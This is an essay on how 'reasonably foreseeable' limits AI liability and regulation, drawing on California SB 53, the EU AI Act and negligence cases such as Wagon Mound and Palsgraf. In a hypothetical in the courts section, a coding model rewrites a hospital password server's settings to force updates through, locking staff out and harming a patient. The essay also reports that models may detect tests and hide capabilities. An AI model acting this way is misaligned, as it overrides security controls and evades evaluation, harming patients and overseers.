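# Foreseeable Risk as the Limit of AI Regulation, and What It Means for Frontier Systems

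## The question and the terms it uses

Reasonable foreseeability is an old limit on legal responsibility. People must guard against harms that a careful person would foresee, and they are generally not liable for other harms. Many AI laws and bills adopt this limit by covering only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable. Critics think the limit is too narrow for the most capable AI models, because no one, including the developer, knows everything such a model can do when it is released. Defenders reply that people cannot carry out a duty to prevent harms that no one can describe.

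Suppose a developer is a few weeks from releasing a model that writes software, summarises medical records, drafts contracts and plans chemistry experiments. Users will soon put it to thousands of other uses, and no one at the company has tried them all. California's Senate Bill 53, listed in the AI law database AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires the developer to publish a report, before or at release, that states the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and by one of a few listed routes. One of those routes is expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the company's staff know to test for it. The dispute is about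 what the company owes the public regarding abilities its staff have not discovered.

### A product with no intended use

The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. This range comes from how developers train the model. A bank that wants to predict loan defaults trains a system on past borrowers to reproduce their known outcomes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call this a task-specific system. To make a general-purpose language model, developers instead hide words in very large quantities of text and train the model to fill the gaps. As it learns, the model builds an internal representation of language that turns out to be useful for translation, programming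 and many other tasks nobody set out to teach it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) counts the ability to perform tasks a system was not trained for as part of what makes it general-purpose. Some of these abilities surprise the developers, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "emergent capabilities" for those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

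A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability of its time. California's act defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability instead, sets no threshold, and lets the boundary shift with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that a model has. Computation is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins. But Wang and colleagues point out that it is a crude measure of danger, because it does not correspond to any particular use that people worry about. The California legislature seems to have expected problems with its definition, since a state department must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update it.

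Product safety law normally starts from a product's intended use. If the maker of a kitchen blender says it is for food, that determines both what to test, such as whether the lid holds when the soup is hot, and which misuses to guard against, such as putting a hand in the jug. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes established standards for managing safety risks as having the same starting point. The EU's AI Act also relies on intended purpose, defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse is hard to identify when a system's purpose is to help with whatever the user asks.

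Testing has the same problem. An evaluator of the bank's loan system has a clear target, a limited range of inputs, and results that another evaluator can reproduce. Evaluators of a general-purpose model fall back on testing broad abilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues judge that scores on such tests are often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks. Ziosi and colleagues add that what a frontier model can do depends on the prompt, the tools it can reach and the systems around it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

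Some products built on general-purpose models still have a specific purpose. The seller of a hiring tool that runs on such a model can foresee unfair rejections about as well as the seller of an older hiring tool could. Foreseeing them is harder for the developer of the underlying model, who may never learn that the hiring tool exists.

### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, such as publicly releasing a model that writes working attack code. It defines risk, as the EU's AI Act does, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. To know the risk from the attack code, one would have to know how likely someone is to use it to shut down a hospital and how badly patients would be harmed.

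Assessors often combine the two by multiplying them and adding up the results over all the outcomes they can list:

$R = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots + p_n s_n$

Here each $p$ is the probability of an outcome and each $s$ its severity. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as a 1 in 100 chance of a single death. (Neither definition insists on multiplication, and many people would rank the large accident as worse.)

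Assessors can work out the sum only if they have values to put into it. *Keep it complex* (Stirling 2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which is uncertainty that can be measured, and uncertainty that cannot. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a study of hazards from asbestos to mad cow disease, distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, assessors know all the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

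Uncertainty and ignorance affect the calculation differently. Under uncertainty, experts might put the yearly chance of the 1,000-death accident anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. Expected deaths then range from 1 a year to 0.0001, a ten-thousandfold difference, but regulators at least know what to study. Under ignorance, some harms are missing from the calculation, so it understates the total by an unknown amount even if every number in it is right.

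Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the European Environment Agency's chief example. They were inert under ordinary conditions and less hazardous in the conventional sense than the substances they replaced. A flawless risk assessment in 1950 would have approved them, because no one had considered the possibility of an ozone hole before 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which such chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

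*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) separates doubt about what the effects will be, and whom they will reach, from doubt about how likely they are. Frontier models present both problems. Stirling adds ambiguity, in which experts disagree about what counts as a harm or a benefit, and more data will not settle the disagreement.

### Four classes of harm

Lawyers sort harms slightly differently, by what the developer knew or could have found out. A risk is known if that kind of harm has already happened or someone has demonstrated it. Fake sexual images of real people are a clear example, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count laws against them in nearly all US states. A known risk can still lack a usable probability. Bengio and colleagues find that the occurrence of such images, and of scams that use AI-generated content, is well documented,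 but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited.

A reasonably foreseeable risk is one that a careful person in the developer's position would identify beforehand, with the knowledge available or obtainable at the time. The word "obtainable" matters because it covers what a test would have revealed as well as what the company already had on file. For example, before releasing models in 2025, several companies tested whether they could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The companies could not rule it out and released the models with additional safeguards. The risk was foreseeable without an attack having to happen first. The next section covers how courts apply the definition.

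Risks that are easy to describe but very hard to assign probabilities to are usually called speculative. One AI example is what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control over important functions of society. One can describe this process in detail, but there is little evidence on how likely it is or how fast it would happen.

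An unforeseen harm is one of a kind that nobody had described before it happened. Nobody can give a current example, because describing the harm would move it into the speculative class. For AI, one can only give an outline, in which a model acquires an emergent capability that no test covers, users discover it, and it leads to a kind of injury that no researcher or regulator had described. Damage to the ozone layer is one past case outside AI. Another is the synthetic hormone diethylstilboestrol, whose effects on the children of patients who took it came as a complete surprise.

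Companies will be tempted to claim this last class too often. The European Environment Agency distinguishes societal ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from institutional ignorance, where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. Most of its historical cases include institutional ignorance. A developer who says that no one could have known may mean that no one at the company knew. A foreseeability standard can reduce that kind of ignorance by requiring the developer to ask others, but it can do much less about societal ignorance.

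### How harms change class

Ozone depletion passed through nearly all of these classes. Nobody had imagined it before 1974. It then became a hypothesis, and later researchers found a hole in the ozone layer over the Antarctic while doing other work. AI-assisted cyberattacks have moved towards the known end much faster. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite security analyses in which AI companies reported that malicious actors, some of them associated with states, were using AI tools in their operations.

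A better explanation can make a risk foreseeable without any new accident. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited invented cases, and those lawyers pleaded that the AI tool was a black box. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication can be a calculable result of a model's architecture and its input, which would make it a foreseeable engineering risk. The argument changes little for the lawyers, since whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents anyway, but it could matter a good deal for the companies that sell the tools if courts come to accept it.

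A manageable risk can also give way to ignorance. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* describes outbreaks that officials treat as a manageable risk at one moment and that leave them in ignorance at another. AI developers can face a similar problem with test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer that thought it had measured a risk may find that its results show only how the model behaves when tested.

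The date of judgement matters because a harm that looks obvious in 2028 may have been speculative in 2026, when the developer had to decide.

### Assessing, paying and stopping

People who argue about foreseeability often conflate three decisions that a legislature can make separately: which risks a developer must assess, which harms the developer must pay for, and when a government may restrict or stop a model.

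Suppose the model from the beginning of this section has been on the market for a year when a user finds an ability that no one had suspected, and someone is harmed as a result. The developer may have fully met its duty to assess, because no careful company would have looked for that ability. Whether it must pay depends on the liability rule. It probably owes nothing if the rule requires proof of carelessness, but it may owe full compensation under strict liability, which requires no such proof. A regulator with the power to order the model off the market could do so immediately, without first deciding what anyone should have foreseen.

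The three decisions also call for different amounts of evidence. Looking for a risk is a fairly light burden, so a weak suspicion may justify it. Stopping a model deprives every user of it, including the great majority who were doing no harm, so most people would want stronger evidence before doing it. Compensation comes after the harm and needs no forecast, though the prospect of paying it may change what a developer does beforehand. Curl and Rozenshtein treat this choice between preventing harm and responding to it as one of the basic decisions in designing any AI rule. One can therefore consistently support a broad duty to assess risks and a narrow power to stop models. California's act deals mainly with assessment. It requires reports and incident notices but no licence before release.

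The main positions differ on which of these tools to use and how early. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

- The California legislature, in the findings of its 2025 act, ties the care that developers should take to the scale of the foreseeable risks.
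- Wang and colleagues would aim rules at the uses of AI and their effects, and only sparingly at the technical properties of models.
- Advocates of precaution would act against serious harm on reasonable grounds for concern, before proof arrives.
- Supporters of strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, whether or not anyone foresaw it.
- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind posted their support, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.
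- President Trump, in the same commentary, calls the warnings about AI a hoax, while Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspects AI companies that lobby for new rules of trying to keep smaller competitors out.

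## How courts decide whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable

Legislators who write "reasonably foreseeable" into an AI bill take the phrase from negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges have worked out its meaning in disputes over ships, railways, hospitals and factories. The leading cases come from several countries, whose courts do not bind one another, but the same five questions recur: who has to foresee the harm, what exactly they have to foresee, how likely the harm has to be, at what date the court judges their knowledge, and who must foreseeably be at risk.

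### One fire, two answers

In the early hours of 30 October 1951, a ship called the Wagon Mound was taking on furnace oil in Sydney Harbour when its engineers carelessly let a large quantity overflow. The oil drifted to a wharf where a company called Morts Dock was repairing two other ships. The company's manager saw the oil, worried about fire and stopped the welding, but resumed it after being advised that it was safe. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably because a piece of hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it. The fire damaged the wharf and both ships.

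Morts Dock sued the company that had chartered the Wagon Mound and lost in the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia (*Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, 1961). After hearing extensive evidence, including some from a distinguished scientist, the trial judge had found that the charterer could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

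The owners of the two ships then sued over the same fire and won, in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). The Privy Council worked from different findings this time, because the trial judge had found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought the oil very difficult to ignite on water, but not impossible.

The judges in the second case explained why the evidence had changed. Under the law of New South Wales at the time, a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to the damage recovered nothing. If Morts Dock had proved that a ship's engineer should have foreseen the fire, the charterer could have replied that the manager who restarted the welding should have foreseen it too. The shipowners did not face that defence. A court may therefore rule that a harm was unforeseeable only because nobody in the case had both the evidence and a reason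 to present it. People who sue an AI developer would have a reason to present evidence of what its staff knew, but much of that evidence would be in the developer's files.

### Whose foresight counts

Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, not just what the defendant actually foresaw. Otherwise, careless people could escape liability by never thinking about the risks. For the Wagon Mound, the reasonable person was someone with the knowledge and experience expected of a ship's chief engineer. A person who does specialist work has to foresee what competent specialists foresee. The law also treats that person as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

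The specialist standard can also protect a defendant. On 13 October 1947, two men were permanently paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and some of the phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be very dangerous, and he inspected each ampoule for cracks before using it. It had not occurred to him that some cracks might be invisible.

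In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal ruled that the anaesthetist had not been negligent, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 generally did not know that disinfectant could leak into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Some hospitals already dyed their disinfectant a deep colour, which would have shown up a leak, but Lord Justice Somervell thought it would be wrong to infer negligence from that alone. A specialist has to keep up with competent colleagues, but need not match the most careful people in the field.

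This standard is harder to apply to frontier models. Anaesthetists were a large profession with textbooks and journals, so a court could find out what most of them knew. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their staff know things about the models that outsiders do not. If all the companies neglect the same risk, a standard based on what they usually know would excuse them all. A judge could avoid this by asking what a careful developer would have known, even if no developer had been that careful. The judge would then need expert witnesses who do not depend on the industry.

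### The kind of harm and the way it happens

Before the Wagon Mound litigation, English courts applied a harsher rule, which made careless parties liable for the direct results of their carelessness even if no one could have foreseen them. In *Polemis* (1921), dock workers carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The Court of Appeal made the charterers pay for the whole ship, although no one could reasonably have anticipated a spark from a falling board.

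Morts Dock relied on this rule. The spilled oil had done slight but foreseeable damage by fouling its slipways, so the company argued that the charterer had to pay for the fire too. The Privy Council rejected both the argument and the rule. Viscount Simonds thought it unjust to hold someone liable for every later disaster, however unforeseeable, because of a small act of carelessness with some trivial foreseeable result. Since then, defendants have been liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

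The difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of damage. Two decisions from 1963, nine months apart, show how much discretion this gives courts.

In the House of Lords case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went exploring, and the younger knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending flames some thirty feet up and burning him severely. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

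The Scottish courts had decided against the boy because an explosion was unforeseeable. On appeal, according to *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 note in the *Sydney Law Review*, the Post Office's lawyer admitted that someone might have foreseen minor burns but argued that a thirty-foot flame was a different kind of thing. All five Law Lords disagreed. A child playing with a paraffin lamp might well burn himself, as this one did, and an explosion was just one way for that to happen. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably. The burns were worse than anyone would have predicted, but a defendant is liable for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of injury.

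The other accident happened in a factory that hardened metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Its loose cover was made of asbestos cement, which factories in England and the United States had used for this purpose for more than twenty years. A workman accidentally knocked the cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people standing nearby. The chemical company ICI, which had similar covers, then found by experiment that above 500 degrees the material gives off water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

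Doughty, one of the injured men, argued that his case was like the boy's because everyone knew that an object falling into the bath might splash and burn someone, and liquid from the bath had burned him. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Lord Pearce, who had also sat in the Edinburgh case and had called that explosion "a variant of the foreseeable", thought it unrealistic to call this eruption a variant of a splash. It came from a chemical change that no one suspected, not from an object displacing liquid. Lord Justice Diplock added that holding the factory liable for any explosion, however carefully it chose what went into the bath, would in effect impose strict liability.

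The two results are hard to reconcile, because in both cases somebody foresaw burns and the burns came about in an unexpected way. The best distinction is probably that people already thought of the lamp as dangerous, while they thought of the cover as safe. A narrower explanation is that the foreseeable danger never threatened Doughty, since a splash of the heavy liquid would have travelled only about a foot and he does not seem to have been that close when the cover went in. The Privy Council doubted the Doughty decision in 2004, according to the case index entry *Doughty v Turner Ltd*.

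An AI developer in court would want to argue that its model had a good record and failed for a reason nobody suspected. That would be hard to argue for a frontier model if the developer had published warnings that the model sometimes behaves unpredictably.

### How likely the harm must be

Almost anything is foreseeable with enough thought, so courts also consider how likely the harm was. The usual starting point is *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 case that the Privy Council later discussed at length in the second Wagon Mound appeal. A batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it severely injured a woman in a quiet road. Balls had reached that road about six times in 28 years. The accident was plainly foreseeable, but a ball was likely to hit somebody there only once in several thousand years. The House of Lords decided that the cricket club could reasonably ignore such a small risk.

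The charterer of the Wagon Mound tried to use this decision, since a fire on the water was also very unlikely. Lord Reid answered that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The cricket club would have had to go to real trouble, while the ship's engineer only had to stop the overflow, which was wasting money and was a criminal offence anyway. A person has to prevent even a remote risk if it is real, meaning that a reasonable person would not dismiss it as far-fetched, and if preventing it costs nothing.

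The American judge Learned Hand had put a similar idea into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the Anna C, carrying flour, broke loose in New York Harbour in January 1944, drifted into a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but there was no one on board to notice the leak. The man in charge of the barge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no good excuse. To decide whether the barge's owner should have had someone on board, Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of the accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss if it happened, $L$. The owner is negligent for leaving out the precaution if

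$B < P \times L$

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He ruled only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to require someone on board during daylight working hours. But lawyers have used the formula ever since as a general account of negligence, and it can be applied to a frontier model.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a test programme that would reliably find a fault that could cause a $1 billion loss, and allow the developer to fix it. The programme is worth its cost if $P$, the probability of the loss without it, is greater than 2% ($20 million divided by $1 billion). Now suppose that experts' estimates of $P$ range from 0.1% to 5%.

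| Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Does the developer owe the $20 million programme? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | No |
| 2% | $20 million | Break-even |
| 5% | $50 million | Yes |

The formula gives no answer here, because the break-even point lies inside the range of estimates. Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the result depends on which average is used. The midpoint between 0.1% and 5% is 2.55%, which is high enough to create the duty. The geometric mean, which some people prefer when estimates differ by a factor of fifty, is about 0.7%, which is too low. In court, the developer would normally win an undecided case, because the person suing has to prove negligence.

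Assuming that the tests always work is also generous. If they would catch the fault only half the time, they prevent only half the expected loss, and the duty begins at a probability of 4% instead of 2%. A larger possible loss lowers the threshold. If the loss would be $20 billion, testing breaks even at a probability of 0.1%.

The formula is still useful when a precaution is very cheap or very expensive. With the original $1 billion loss and a reliable test, a developer must run any test that costs less than $1 million and need not run one that costs more than $50 million, whichever expert is right. The experts' disagreement matters only for tests that cost between those amounts. In those cases it may be worth spending money to narrow the range of estimates, which raises the question of how much a developer must do to estimate the risk.

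### Unlikely catastrophes and the quality of the evidence

US environmental law once dealt with very small probabilities differently. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. From 1978, if an agency lacked important information and could not get it at a tolerable cost, it had to include a "worst case analysis" before going ahead. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that issued the rules, dropped this requirement in 1986, complaining in the Federal Register that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

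CEQ's new definition of "reasonably foreseeable", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) reproduces, still covered impacts with catastrophic consequences, even if their probability was low. But the analysis of those impacts needed the support of "credible scientific evidence", could not rest on "pure conjecture", and had to stay within the "rule of reason", a principle judges use so that agencies don't have to discuss remote and highly speculative effects.

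In 1983 CEQ had proposed that agencies should deal with missing information only for impacts above a threshold probability. It withdrew the proposal after critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms. The 1986 rule instead filters risks by the quality of the evidence, so a one-in-a-million accident would count if engineers could model it properly, but an unsupported guess would not, however frightening. Agencies did not have to state a probability, although CEQ encouraged them to when the figures were fairly reliable.

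Many people asked CEQ to define "credible scientific evidence". It took the meaning of "credible" from a dictionary, "capable of being believed", and otherwise referred agencies to methods that scientists generally accept. It refused to be more precise because the rule had to cover so many kinds of projects. But it insisted that agencies report responsible opposing views as well as the evidence for their own.

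This filter would suit some frontier risks better than others. Researchers can run a controlled experiment on whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, and most scientists would accept the method even if they argued about the result. Scientists agree much less on how to study whether people might gradually lose control of AI systems. A developer could leave that risk out on the grounds that no generally accepted method exists for studying it. The developer's critics could answer that the rule protects minority views based on sound research.

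The 1986 definition governed only what agencies had to assess, not who had to pay for damage, and it is no longer in force as a government-wide rule. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 8 January 2026, removed all of the council's regulations under the act. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*, CEQ had concluded that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies, a reason unrelated to the definition's merits. Agencies now work mainly from their own procedures. Someone drafting an AI law could still copy the 1986 wording, but could not cite it as current federal practice.

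### The date of judgement and the problem of hindsight

The two paralysed men's case reached the Court of Appeal in 1954. By then a leading 1951 textbook had warned doctors never to keep ampoules of anaesthetic in alcohol or spirit, and the profession knew about invisible cracks. Lord Justice Denning said that it would be negligent in 1954 not to realise the danger, but that "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He judged Dr Graham by what an anaesthetist could have known on the day of the operations.

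He also thought that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. This matters for AI because developers usually keep a model on the market for months or years. A developer may have had no reason to suspect a fault on the day of release, but if researchers publish a clear demonstration of it in March and the developer has changed nothing by June, a court would judge its conduct in June by what it should have known by then.

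Keeping to the right date is hard because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Judges have long known about the problem. In the first Privy Council appeal over the Wagon Mound, Viscount Simonds remarked that "After the event even a fool is wise". But a judge or juror who is aware of the bias may still be subject to it.

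The Hand formula shows how much hindsight could distort a ruling. Suppose a careful expert would have put the probability of the $1 billion loss at 1% before release. The expected loss is then $10 million, so the developer was not negligent in skipping the $20 million programme. If knowing that the loss happened pushes the judge's estimate up to 3%, the expected loss becomes $30 million and the same conduct is negligent.

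A developer's own records can make this worse. If its staff listed 2,000 things that might go wrong with a model and one of them happened, the claimant's lawyer would show the court that one entry. The other 1,999 are the best evidence of how hard it was to know which one to worry about, even though they look irrelevant after the event. If courts ignore them, they will give companies a reason to write less down.

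The best protection against hindsight is evidence of what people did before they knew the outcome. In the factory, two men walked up to the bath to see where the cover had gone, and they would hardly have done that if they had expected it to erupt. The Sydney evidence at first points the other way, because the wharf manager stopped the welding for fear of a fire. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would be dated test results, internal warnings, the safeguards other developers used at the time, and forecasts made before release.

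### To whom the harm must be foreseeable

Helen Palsgraf was waiting for a train on a railway platform in New York. Some distance away, two guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a parcel out of his arms. It was about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper, with no sign that it contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, which injured her.

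In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), Chief Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals ruled that the railway owed Helen Palsgraf nothing. The guards might have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but nothing suggested danger to a person standing so far away. In his view, a duty of care extends only to people whom a reasonable person would see as at risk. When the court refused to rehear the case later that year, it added that the answer would be the same even if she had been standing closer.

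Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty to the world at large not to create unreasonable danger, and that a careless person should compensate whoever is hurt, including people outside the obvious danger zone. But he required a sufficiently close causal connection between the carelessness and the injury, and admitted that nobody had ever fully defined how close it must be.

The disagreement matters for general-purpose models because they can injure people who have never used them. Under Cardozo's approach, a patient harmed when a model damaged a hospital's computers would have to show that the developer should have foreseen danger to patients. That would be fairly easy if the developer sold the model to companies that run hospital networks, and harder if another firm had built it into a product the developer had never heard of. Under Andrews's approach, the patient would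 not have to show this and could move directly to the question of cause.

Cardozo did allow an exception for acts, such as shooting, that are so dangerous to anyone within range that a person who does them has a duty close to that of an insurer. Someone who believes that releasing a frontier model is this dangerous could build on the exception, but would first have to show that the danger was apparent, which the two sides usually dispute.

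### One failure, three descriptions

Suppose a contractor asks a coding model to install a backlog of software updates on a hospital network overnight. The server that checks staff passwords keeps rejecting the updates, so the model rewrites the server's settings to let them through. The new settings spread to every site, and by morning no doctor or nurse can log in. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a stroke patient gets treatment too late. Before release, the developer had tested the model for faulty code and for willingness to help with cyberattacks, but not for rewriting a server's settings to force updates through.

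Was the harm reasonably foreseeable? There are at least three fair descriptions of what happened:

1. Software that the model had changed stopped working, and someone who depended on it came to harm.
2. The model got round an obstacle by changing a system that nobody had asked it to touch, and this shut other people out.
3. The model rewrote the settings of a password server, the settings spread to every site, and the staff could not log in on the morning that a stroke patient needed them.

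All three are true. Anyone who sells a coding tool can foresee the first, and practically nobody could foresee the third. Whether a developer could foresee the second depends on what was known at the time. If researchers had already published tests in which models behaved like this, a careful developer should have known about the danger. The developer has a much better defence if no one had ever seen the behaviour.

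The patient's lawyer will use the broad description and the developer's lawyer the detailed one. The House of Lords decision about the manhole rules out the most detailed version, because a defendant can be liable without foreseeing the exact chain of events, but it does not settle how general the description should be. The patient would argue that the model, like the paraffin lamp, was a known source of danger that caused a familiar kind of harm in an unusual way. The developer would argue that it had guarded against bad code, and that a model deliberately working around a security control was as different from bad code as the eruption was from a splash.

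How the harm is described also changes the numbers in the Hand formula, because a broader category includes more events and so has a higher probability. The developer might estimate a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss from any software failure, but a 0.1% chance of a loss that size from a model getting around a security control. The expected losses would be $50 million and $1 million, so the formula would require a $20 million precaution against the first risk but not the second.

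Here at least, one can choose sensibly by weighing the cost of a precaution against all the losses it would prevent, however they are described. If the $20 million would pay for a system that made the model ask a person before changing anything important, the system would prevent ordinary blunders as well as this strange one, so the developer should add up the probabilities of both. If the money would pay only for tests of how models behave around password servers, the developer should use the narrower probability.

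That tells a court whether the developer was careless. For the developer to have to pay for this patient's injury, the injury must also be of a foreseeable kind. One could treat it as foreseeable if the precaution the developer owed would also have prevented it. This fits the manhole case, since a watchman would have kept the boys away from both fire and explosion. But it fits the cauldron case poorly, because the Court of Appeal decided against Doughty even though keeping the cover out of the bath would have prevented both the splash and the eruption.

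Legislators can remove some of this uncertainty by deciding for themselves how specifically to describe the harm. California's act does this by listing the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. A judge applying such a list has less freedom to redescribe the event, although lawyers can still argue about whether it fits an item on the list. A harm that nobody thought to list may also fall outside the law.

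## Foreseeable risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in several ways. For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, it limits the risks a company must look for. For the most capable general-purpose models, it is part of the definition of the risks the rules cover. Since 2 December 2026, it has also helped determine whether companies may sell certain image generators.

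Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI model or system and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product that uses one, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

### High-risk systems

High-risk systems include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Their providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* text divides the work into four steps, in paragraph 2:

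- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from monitoring after release;
- (d) adopt measures against the risks identified in step (a).

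Under step (a), the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants should expect it to favour men if it learned from companies that mostly hired men. Under step (b), the provider must also consider misuse, such as a manager using the ranking to choose whom to dismiss. The definition of misuse in Article 3(13) includes interaction with other AI systems, so the provider should also think about applicants who ask a chatbot to write whatever the tool will rank highest. Providers decide their product's intended purpose, but under the European Commission's text of Article 3, that purpose includes uses described in sales material as well as in instructions. If a provider's brochure recommends the tool for deciding promotions, that use is part of its intended purpose.

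Step (c) has no foreseeability limit. Suppose that, a year after release, monitoring data show that the tool marks down people who apply at night, many of whom work shifts or look after children. The provider must evaluate this risk even if no careful provider would have foreseen it. The foreseeability limit therefore matters most before release, and providers cannot rely on it once monitoring data show a risk.

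The provider probably has to fix the night-time problem as well as evaluate it, even though step (d) requires measures only against the risks from step (a). The Act describes the process as continuous and iterative, so a risk that monitoring has revealed is a known risk the next time the provider goes through step (a). Article 9(5) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks from the whole of paragraph 2, as far as technically feasible.

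Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. This excludes some risks that are easy to foresee. For example, if most large employers in an industry buy the same hiring tool, one unfair judgement could shut an applicant out of the whole industry, but a single provider can hardly eliminate that risk through design.

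Providers don't have to remove every risk that passes these filters, but the remaining risk must be acceptable. The article does not specify who decides that. The testing rules also favour risks that have already been anticipated, because Article 9(8) requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has set beforehand, and a provider cannot set a threshold for a failure it has not thought of.

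### A ban that depends on foreseeability

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act. Among other things, it banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented.

The ban plainly covers an app made for this purpose. An ordinary image generator is a harder case. Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider may not sell one if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that people observe or report. The law firm William Fry points out in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that the ability to make such images does not alone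 trigger the ban, so for general image tools the practical question is whether the safeguards are good enough.

The word "reproducible" makes the test easier to apply than the negligence test. An inspector can type in the same request several times and see whether the image appears, which is simpler than working out what a company should have known on some past date. But this works only because the harm is already well known and everyone knows what to type. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

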